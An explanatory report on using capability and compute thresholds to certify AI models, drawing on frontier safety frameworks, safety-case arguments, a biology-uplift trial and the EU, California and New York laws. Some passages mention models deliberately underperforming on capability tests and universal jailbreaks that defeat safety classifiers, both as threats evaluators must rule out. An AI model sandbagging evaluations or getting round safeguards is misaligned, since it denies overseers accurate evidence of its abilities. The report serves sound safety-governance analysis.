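# Can capability thresholds certify an AI deployment without evidence about the model itself?

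## What it means to certify a model by a threshold

AI developers and the governments that regulate them often decide how closely to examine an advanced model by comparing it with a threshold set in advance. The threshold may be based on what the model can do, such as help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It may also be based on how much computation was used in training, or how much the model differs from one the developer has already examined. Developers can release a model that falls below the threshold with fewer tests, and sometimes without testing that model at all.

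Suppose a company wants to release a new model, a smaller and cheaper version of its main product, without having tested it for dangerous abilities. When a regulator asks why the release is safe, the company answers that the model falls below the capability threshold. That answer may well be correct, but it relies on several unstated claims, some of them about models other than the company's own.

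### Triggers and certificates

Most capability thresholds come from frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. The threshold is the central element of these frameworks. It is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer judges that a model needs stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The frameworks have also served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

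A developer can use a threshold as a trigger that obliges it to act once a model crosses it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, the duty begins earlier, during development. OpenAI first applied the Critical level in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* designated the model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and tied stronger safeguards to that finding.

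The same threshold becomes a certificate when a developer treats a model's failure to reach it as permission to deploy. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained both uses in a single paragraph. Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place. It could also deploy, under its ordinary safeguards, a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Certifying a model in this second way required comprehensive testing, a written report and a decision by the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to the passages of the policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, centres on a safety roadmap and Risk Reports.

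The two uses are logically independent. The rule that a model above the threshold needs more safeguards implies nothing about a model below it, just as a silent smoke alarm is no evidence against a gas leak. Errors also have different effects in the two uses. An imperfect trigger still does some good, since each model that crosses the threshold gets safeguards it would otherwise have lacked. But when a certificate is wrong, it does harm because the developer has stopped looking for problems.

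Google DeepMind does not treat its main thresholds as certificates. The company says it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches one of its Critical Capability Levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added a lower set, the Tracked Capability Levels. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company uses these to begin proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant.

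### The three premises

To work as a certificate, a threshold needs a general claim behind it, which one can write as follows:

For every model m with capability c(m) ≤ T, deployed under conditions D, risk r(m, D) ≤ R.

T is the threshold, and R is the highest risk the developer or regulator will accept. D is the set of deployment conditions (access, tools, safeguards and scale of use) under which the claim should hold. The whole statement is the coverage claim, and it concerns an entire class of models, many of which nobody has built yet.

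To apply this premise to the small model, m*, the company needs two more. One is the membership claim, that m* is at or below the threshold, or c(m*) ≤ T. The other is that the company will deploy m* under D rather than a looser arrangement. If all three premises are true, it follows that r(m*, D) ≤ R, and nobody has to test m* for danger. This makes the certificate appealing to a company with many models and few evaluators.

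Frameworks often leave the coverage claim unstated, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They argue that a developer who relies on its own thresholds must explain why systems below them are safe enough to deploy in the chosen way, not just prove that it followed its framework. This is hard to explain because capability is only a stand-in for risk, which is how Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, describes its use in the frameworks. Risk also depends on propensity (what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do), on how many people use the model, and on what they use it for, all of which can differ between two equally capable models.

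Another difficulty with R is that nobody can yet measure r with much confidence. Buhl and colleagues sketch a limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give 0.1% over a period of deployment as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, decline to name a figure because they think it would suggest a rigour that current methods lack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, treats capability thresholds as a workable compromise because limits on risk would give the most direct basis for decisions, but reliable estimates of risk are not yet available.

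The simplest way for the membership claim to fail is for the threshold to be unclear. Pistillo gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction, a phrase in OpenAI's December 2023 framework that observers could reasonably interpret differently. Even when the threshold is clear, a developer has only an estimate of c(m*). A common remedy is a safety margin, the distance between the permitted level and the level thought dangerous. If a developer thinks that danger begins at 100 on some scale of ability, and its estimates can be too low by 15, it can set T at 80 so that a model that qualifies is still below 100 even if its estimate is wrong. A lower T makes the coverage claim easier to believe, but fewer models qualify.

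A single scale is a simplification, because frameworks set separate thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and other fields. A full certificate therefore needs a membership claim for each field. Goemans and colleagues add that a developer must show that individually acceptable risks remain acceptable in combination.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after release. How a company releases a model also matters, because it can withdraw a chat service that runs on its own servers but cannot recall downloadable weights, the numbers that make up the model. Deployment conditions can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on a model that another firm maintains and may update without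 notice. An application may therefore end up running a different model from the one that was certified.

### How the doubts add up

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their own safety argument treats each claim as simply true once the developer has supported it. They suggest that attaching a probability to each claim, and carrying the probabilities through the argument, might give a more measured picture. For a certificate the arithmetic is short. Let A, B and C be the events that the coverage claim, the membership claim and the claim about deployment conditions are false. The certificate is void if at least one of these events occurs, and the probability of that cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound:

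P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

If, for illustration, the premise about coverage has a 5% chance of being false, the one about membership 10%, and the one about deployment conditions 5%, the certificate has up to a 20% chance of being void, although no single premise looked weak. This upper bound holds however the failures are related. The chance is 18.8% (1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95) if the failures are independent, and 10% if they overlap as much as possible.

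If a certificate is void, the developer has lost its reason for thinking that the risk is below R, though the model may still be harmless. The chance that a certificate is void can easily push the overall risk well above R. Suppose that R is 0.1%, as in the example from Clymer and colleagues, that the certificate has a 20% chance of being void, and that a model with a void certificate carries a risk of 2%. The overall risk could then reach 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%, nearly five times the limit. Most of that comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

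The same sum shows roughly how much testing can lower the bound. A test of m* for dangerous abilities bears mostly on the membership claim. If it cut the doubt about that claim from 10% to 1%, the bound would fall from 20% to 11%. The remaining doubt concerns the threshold and how the company deploys the model, and more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

### Untested does not mean unknown

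A company that has run no tests on a model may still know what data it used, how much computation it spent and which earlier model it started from. The evidence behind a membership claim is therefore a matter of degree.

| Grade of evidence | What the company knows about its small model | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Class only | It belongs to a type of model for which someone has set a line | Nearly everything particular to this model |
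| Facts of development | Training compute, data, parent model, later modifications | Whether training produced abilities that these facts do not predict |
| Light benchmarks | Scores on general tests of knowledge, coding or text prediction | How general scores translate into dangerous abilities |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Results on tasks in fields such as biology or cybersecurity | What the model tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold |
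| Tests of propensity and safeguards | Conduct in trial situations, and the results of attempts to defeat the safeguards | Conduct in situations that the testers did not foresee |

Model-specific evidence here means evidence from testing the model in question, and it begins with the light benchmarks. Facts about the model's development also concern the model, but the company gets them from its own records without running it. The best known is training compute, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes regulators have used as a proxy. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an initial filter at best. Because algorithms improve, the same amount of computation produces more capable models each year, so developers also use effective compute, which adjusts training compute for these improvements so that models from different years can be compared. The other important fact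 is lineage. If the small model's parent has been fully assessed, it can serve as a reference model, which is a model whose results the company uses to vouch for another.

Facts about a model's development can support a membership claim only to the extent that they predict the model's abilities. The abilities of a machine built to a specification are very predictable, and engineers in older industries rely on that. Lee and colleagues argue that AI models are not predictable in this way, because developers train them on a general objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what they can do. If they are right, the records of a training run describe how a model was made, but its abilities still have to be measured. This objection is weaker for a small model that closely follows a tested parent than for one that differs greatly from earlier models, but it applies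 to both.

Light benchmarks narrow the gap with little effort, though they are also proxies. In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered a starting point for shared safety standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The measure would combine other evaluations with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. A rough measure may be enough to trigger this requirement, but its faults would matter more in a certificate. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories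 and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model with a weak perplexity score could therefore do much better once a user lets it reason at length.

Dangerous-capability tests have a similar problem, because a model's score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its full ability. This work is called elicitation, and it can involve prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or more computing time. A low score after weak elicitation may mostly reflect the testers' lack of effort.

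### The inability argument

A developer can reach the certificate's conclusion by testing the model. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues define as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. A safety case applies to one system, unlike a framework, which applies to every frontier model a company builds. Its readers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convincingly argues otherwise.

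The simplest argument for such a case, the inability argument, is that the model could not cause the harm even if nobody restrained it. Clymer and colleagues compare it to saying that a diamond is safe from a particular robber because the robber is an infant. They contrast it with arguments that rely on restraining the model, on its good conduct or on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers.

In their version, the argument needs six premises. First, a red team, a group of experts who play the attacker, has worked out how users or the model itself could cause the harm. Second, the team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe exercises chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. Third, the model fails these tasks even after being fine-tuned to pass them. Fourth, fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities the tasks require. Fifth, the model will stay incapable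 during deployment, even as it learns or people modify it. Sixth, the red team is competitive with real users and with the model at finding ways to cause harm.

Goemans and colleagues developed a template of this kind for cyberattacks. In one of their risk models, a person without technical training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure with the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. They test for this with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how novices and apprentices score without the model. They then test the model and have to show that they have not underestimated its ability, either through poor elicitation or because it deliberately underperformed. The template starts with the easiest routes to harm, on the reasoning that a model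 unable to help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

Goemans and colleagues also attach "defeaters", ways a claim could fail despite the evidence, to the steps. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly on. Another is that a state with private data on software flaws may fine-tune the model better than the evaluators could. For the second problem, they recommend a more conservative threshold, which is in effect a safety margin.

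Unlike the threshold certificate, the inability argument makes the coverage claim explicit, because the red team has to justify the link between failing the tasks and being harmless. It also uses measured results instead of inferences about class or lineage. And it depends far less on the deployment conditions, since it assumes a model without restraints, even one whose weights anyone can download. But it requires a full round of testing for each model, an expense that the company with the small model hoped to avoid.

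Testing still leaves some doubt because, as Clymer and colleagues concede, researchers do not yet understand well when fine-tuning brings out an ability. They nevertheless rate the argument as potentially strong enough to show on its own that catastrophic risk is acceptably low. They rate its scalability as weak, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. In cybersecurity, the argument is already unavailable for a model such as Astra. It remains available mainly for less capable models, perhaps including the company's small one.

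The argument also weakens over time. In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer allows for some additional training and a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model. Once progress has used up that allowance, the developer must write a new case. Clymer and colleagues let developers forecast such gains by extrapolating the relation between training compute and capability, if they can show a comfortable margin. The case for a tested model therefore also rests partly on facts about development, although the forecast starts from a measured ability.

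## The biological weapons threshold: how it was set and why tests did not settle it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a threshold for biological weapons, the level of ability at which a model could give real help to someone trying to make one. All three test their models against it. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model so close to the threshold that the company treated it as dangerous without being sure it was. Both companies had tested these models, unlike the small model in the earlier example, so the two releases show how firm a membership claim can be when a developer has evidence about the model itself.

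### From a tolerated risk to a level of ability

In principle, a developer can work out where the threshold belongs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes three steps. A company or regulator first decides how much risk it will accept, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. It then builds a risk model, which traces the ways an AI system could lead to that harm. Finally, it sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the modeled risk would exceed the accepted amount.

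For biological weapons, the risk model needs a harm scenario, such as an attack that kills thousands of people; an actor, such as a small group with some scientific training; and a bottleneck, the part of the work where such groups usually fail. The AI model matters to the extent that it helps the group get past the bottleneck.

Some invented numbers show how the calculation runs. Suppose that groups of this kind make 10 attempts a year, that 1% of attempts succeed, and that each success kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths without AI is:

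10 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1,000 a year

Suppose also that society will tolerate 100 more expected deaths a year in exchange for the benefits of AI. If p is the success rate that would exhaust this tolerance, then:

10 × p × 10,000 = 1,100, so p = 1.1%

The threshold is therefore the level of ability at which a model's help raises the success rate from 1% to 1.1%, an increase of one tenth. To find that level, the developer still has to know how the success rate depends on the model's ability. If it knew that models scoring above 60 on some test would raise the rate by that much, it could set the threshold at 60, or lower for a safety margin.

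The result depends heavily on the inputs. If each attack killed 100,000 people, a success rate of 1.01% would exhaust the same tolerance. If there were one attempt a year and a success killed 1,000 people, the rate could rise to 11%. The permitted improvement in the success rate therefore ranges from 1% to elevenfold. The calculation also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. In the original example, a model that encouraged one more group a year to try would exhaust the tolerance even if it gave the group no useful help.

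Nobody can measure most of these inputs. Koessler and colleagues point out that there is little data from past incidents, so estimates have to come from modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. They also note that the risks of rare, very severe events are generally hard to estimate. No single party has all the relevant information, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points.

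Measurement cannot determine the tolerated risk, because it is a value judgement. Other industries offer little guidance. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. The period over which harm is counted also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a weapon that takes several years to develop.

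For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that a risk threshold inform the choice of a capability threshold without determining it. They also observed in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. This tends to make thresholds too strict, since other obstacles may prevent the harm. A certificate based on such a threshold would err on the side of safety. However, they warn that companies have an incentive to produce low estimates of risk, which would make thresholds looser.

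An outsider can rarely tell which of these errors a developer has made. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of twelve companies, and each company received less than 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate. Without a stated tolerance, the coverage claim has no value for R, so nobody can check whether the threshold keeps risk below it.

### How the three developers word their thresholds

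None of the three developers states its biological threshold as a number. Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets one threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework makes much the same distinction between its High and Critical levels. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, instead distinguishes by the scale of the harm and also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

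| Threshold | Whom the model helps | How much | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Helps them "significantly" to make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replaces one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
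| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Enables the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without human intervention | Not stated |
| Google, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Causes additional expected harm at a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
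| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | A world without generative AI |

The companies are largely worried about the same people. Each company's lower threshold concerns people who lack the skill or resources to make a biological weapon alone, and who far outnumber the experts.

They are much less clear about how much help is too much. Google's wording is the closest to the calculation above because it refers to expected harm, but Google does not say how much expected harm counts as severe. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not say how far a model may raise the probability of such harm. In the invented example, the model reaches the limit when the success rate rises to 1.1%. A reasonable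 evaluator could say that the model had not enabled anyone to do anything, because 98.9% of attempts still fail, while another could call its help plainly meaningful because of the 100 extra deaths.

The baseline matters because a developer can make a model look harmless by comparing it with last year's. If ten successive models each raise the success rate by 5% over the one before, each stays within the 10% limit. Together, they raise the rate by 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), which in the example means about 630 more expected deaths a year, against a tolerance of 100. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, would reveal the total increase. Koessler and colleagues warn of a related problem when companies count the risk from their competitors' future systems as part of the background. Each company may then behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to.

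A fixed baseline does not fully protect against this, because it only determines whether a model is over the threshold. When deciding on safeguards, Google may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor.

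Google is unusually open about using thresholds as a certificate. It deems the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of its levels, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to the harms in question. In biology, a model must therefore stay below the lower, tracked level to be certified this way. This reasoning depends on Google having found the important routes to harm, since it derives its critical levels from the main routes it can foresee.

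### Safeguards before a verdict

Anthropic's original policy tied levels of model capability to AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Looking back on that policy, Anthropic (2026) describes ASL-2 and ASL-3 as sets of required safeguards, with ASL-3 stricter and meant for more capable models. The company left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

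ASL-3 is mainly a defence against people with fairly modest resources and expertise who want chemical or biological weapons. Its main component is classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic exempts only trusted users from the classifiers, rewards people who find weaknesses, and protects the model's weights against theft. In May 2025 it narrowed the security requirements to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, and that stolen weights were less likely to cause this than a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards for almost any request.

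In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having concluded that the model had passed the threshold. It could do this because in October 2024 it had changed its policy, which had relied on evaluations specified in advance, to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. Under such a rule, failing to make that case is enough reason for a developer to strengthen its safeguards, even without proof of danger.

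In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology, but that it was very close to building systems that were. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology, again as a precaution.

OpenAI's procedure helps explain why tests can leave the question open. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and decides in advance what scores would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. If the scores stay below those marks, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached the High threshold and recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts. The verdict then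 rests on a judgement of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

OpenAI also regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do, because techniques for using models keep improving. Certifying that a model is below a threshold requires an upper bound. If a test shows that a model's ability is at least 40 on some scale, the model has passed a threshold of 30, but it could still be above a threshold of 60. To use a test result as a certificate, the developer has to add a safety margin for abilities the testers failed to elicit.

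Google adds such a margin through "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and that its risks remain acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. This may be right if the alert was too sensitive, but it makes the size of the margin depend on the same judgement that the margin is supposed to protect against.

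In February 2026 Anthropic named this problem the "zone of ambiguity". Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had looked for better evidence, including by supporting a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous. The studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

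The uncertainty also made it harder for Anthropic to persuade other companies and governments to act. It had hoped that a model reaching an important threshold would provide the evidence, but its own doubts left it with a weak case. Anthropic has since stopped writing lists of controls for future levels of ability. It now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk from its systems, and has committed to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for non-novel weapons. These protections let the company keep releasing models while it remains unclear whether they have crossed the threshold.

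### The laboratory trial

The trial that Anthropic supported was designed to measure directly what the quick tests only suggest. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the Internet, and 76 to use only the Internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model a procedure with both legitimate and harmful uses. Nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

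The study's design suits the thresholds well. The comparison group had no access to AI models, which matches Google's baseline and is close to OpenAI's. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. These included the Claude Opus 4 series, which Anthropic had released under ASL-3 a few weeks earlier.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the Internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the Internet group. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps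 the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Under their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), so AI might have made the novices somewhat less successful or more than doubled their success.

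The low completion rates made the trial much less informative than planned. The expected completion rates for the core tasks were 18.8% in the Internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A small effect would be far harder to detect. In the invented example, the tolerance allows AI to raise the success rate by only a tenth. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 23,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, from 6.6% to about 7.3%. A threshold derived from a low tolerance may therefore be too strict for any feasible trial to check.

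Estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on expert judgement, so the forecasts made for the trial also matter. In a companion survey, subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 12% of the Internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. One small trial cannot show that experts always overestimate how much AI can help novices, but the error is large enough to cast doubt on a threshold that depends on such estimates.

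Even with better statistics, the study would have had several gaps. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a complete project, as a real group would. They were also inexperienced with AI. They had four hours of training, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, and note that newer systems specialised in biology make fewer errors in some of the relevant work.

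Participants could also switch freely between models, and two new ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to them during the trial. The result therefore reflects the effect of a changing set of models on these novices, and it cannot show whether Claude Opus 4 was above or below the threshold.

The most basic obstacle is that nobody had said what result would count as crossing the threshold. Suppose a perfect trial had shown that AI makes success exactly 1.4 times as likely. In the invented example, if this ratio applied to whole attempts, the success rate would rise to 1.4% and expected deaths would rise by 400 a year, four times the tolerance. A developer that counted only a tripling of the success rate as meaningful would conclude from the same result that the model was well below the threshold. That developer would already find the actual trial reassuring, since Hong and colleagues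 think the average effect per task is unlikely to exceed 2.6-fold.

A developer could remove this obstacle by setting the criteria before the trial. That would prevent the developer from deciding what counts as meaningful after seeing the results, though it would not make the measurements more accurate. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) proposes a way to judge when a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons exceeds a threshold.

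Not all of the developers' thresholds cover that whole range. Google's includes radiological weapons, but Anthropic's current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological abilities to a list of topics for further research, which have no High or Critical level. A model could therefore be below every weapons threshold set by Anthropic and OpenAI and still give material help with a radiological weapon. OpenAI has committed to strengthening its safeguards in such a case, in consultation with the United States government. It gives nuclear risks priority over radiological ones in its research because it expects them to be substantially more severe.

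Attention has meanwhile moved to more advanced threats, and in May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons to follow the danger more closely. A trial with novices cannot test a model against this threshold, because it concerns well-funded teams that lack a specialist of a kind numbering only a few hundred. A comparable experiment would require recruiting many such teams and giving some the model and others a specialist. Evidence on this threshold will probably have to come from narrower tests and expert judgement, as it did for the easier threshold.

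### Near the threshold and far below it

A developer that makes a membership claim without testing has less evidence than Anthropic had for Claude Opus 4. Suppose the company with the small model derived it from a flagship in the zone of ambiguity, and its records show that the small model costs less to run and learned from much the same data. The company would have to estimate from these facts how the small model would score on biology tests, then infer from the estimated scores how much the model would help a novice. Anthropic could not make that second inference with confidence even for a model it had tested. If the small model is close to the flagship in ability, the company faces the same doubt, along with uncertainty about the scores themselves.

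A defender of threshold certificates can reply that most of this doubt disappears for a model far below the threshold. Anthropic complained that its models now pass most of the quick tests, which implies that it could once cite failures on them as evidence of low risk. OpenAI made that argument for all its models as late as April 2025. A quick test can thus be much more informative when a model fails it than when it passes, provided the testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. The trial also offers some support for certifying models that nobody has tested. If the leading models of mid-2025, without classifiers, probably did not make novices more than 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, a much weaker model should not have done so either.

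This reply holds only if the developer knows that the model is much weaker in biology in particular. A small model with extra training on biological data could be poor at most things and still be good at biology. The evidence therefore has to include training data as well as size and computing power. The margin must also be wide enough to allow for better elicitation later, and the record on this is discouraging. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer, which the company replaced in October 2024 with informal estimates of how further progress would affect a model's abilities. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer it needed.

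The baseline can sometimes show, without a test, that a very weak model is below the threshold. One possible baseline for Anthropic's novel weapons threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under that baseline, a model no better at biology than those cannot cross the threshold, because any help it gives was already available. The company with the small model could use this argument if its model were that weak, but a cheaper version of a 2026 flagship may well be much stronger.

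## Training compute as a legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all sort AI models by how much computation went into training them. A developer can calculate this figure without running the model, so these laws apply a threshold without any model-specific evidence.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs while training a model. The usual estimate for a language model is:

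C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes:

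6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Meta released two models in 2024 that fall on either side of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The larger has roughly 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which required about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The smaller would also have crossed the EU's threshold if Meta had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. Both models are below the threshold of 10²⁶ in the two American laws.

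An outsider can make a similar estimate from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that speed, 5,300 chips would need about ten weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

### Duties on each side of the line

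The AI Act places duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk" beyond those that apply to all general-purpose models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Systemic risk is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*).

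The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the training-compute threshold in the consolidated text of 27 July is still 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

California's law set a higher compute threshold and added a revenue test. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. New York adopted the same two figures in the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

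| Law | Line | Main duties above it | What remains below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties on documentation, transparency and copyright |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Every developer: publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers: also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments | None of these duties, though the law encourages developers to report incidents |
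| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same as in California, but with 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement | None of these duties |

In the American laws, exceeding the compute threshold does not by itself oblige a developer to assess catastrophic risk, because that duty also depends on revenue. A company with revenue of $400 million could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and publish little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Revenue is not evidence of what a model can do, though it may be a fair guide to how much regulation a company can afford.

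The EU's compute threshold is less rigid than the American ones because a provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model should not be in the systemic-risk class. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must show that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the class. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines require the argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). In practice, the provider will need test results to support it.

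The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Its criteria include the model's size, training data, capabilities and number of users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

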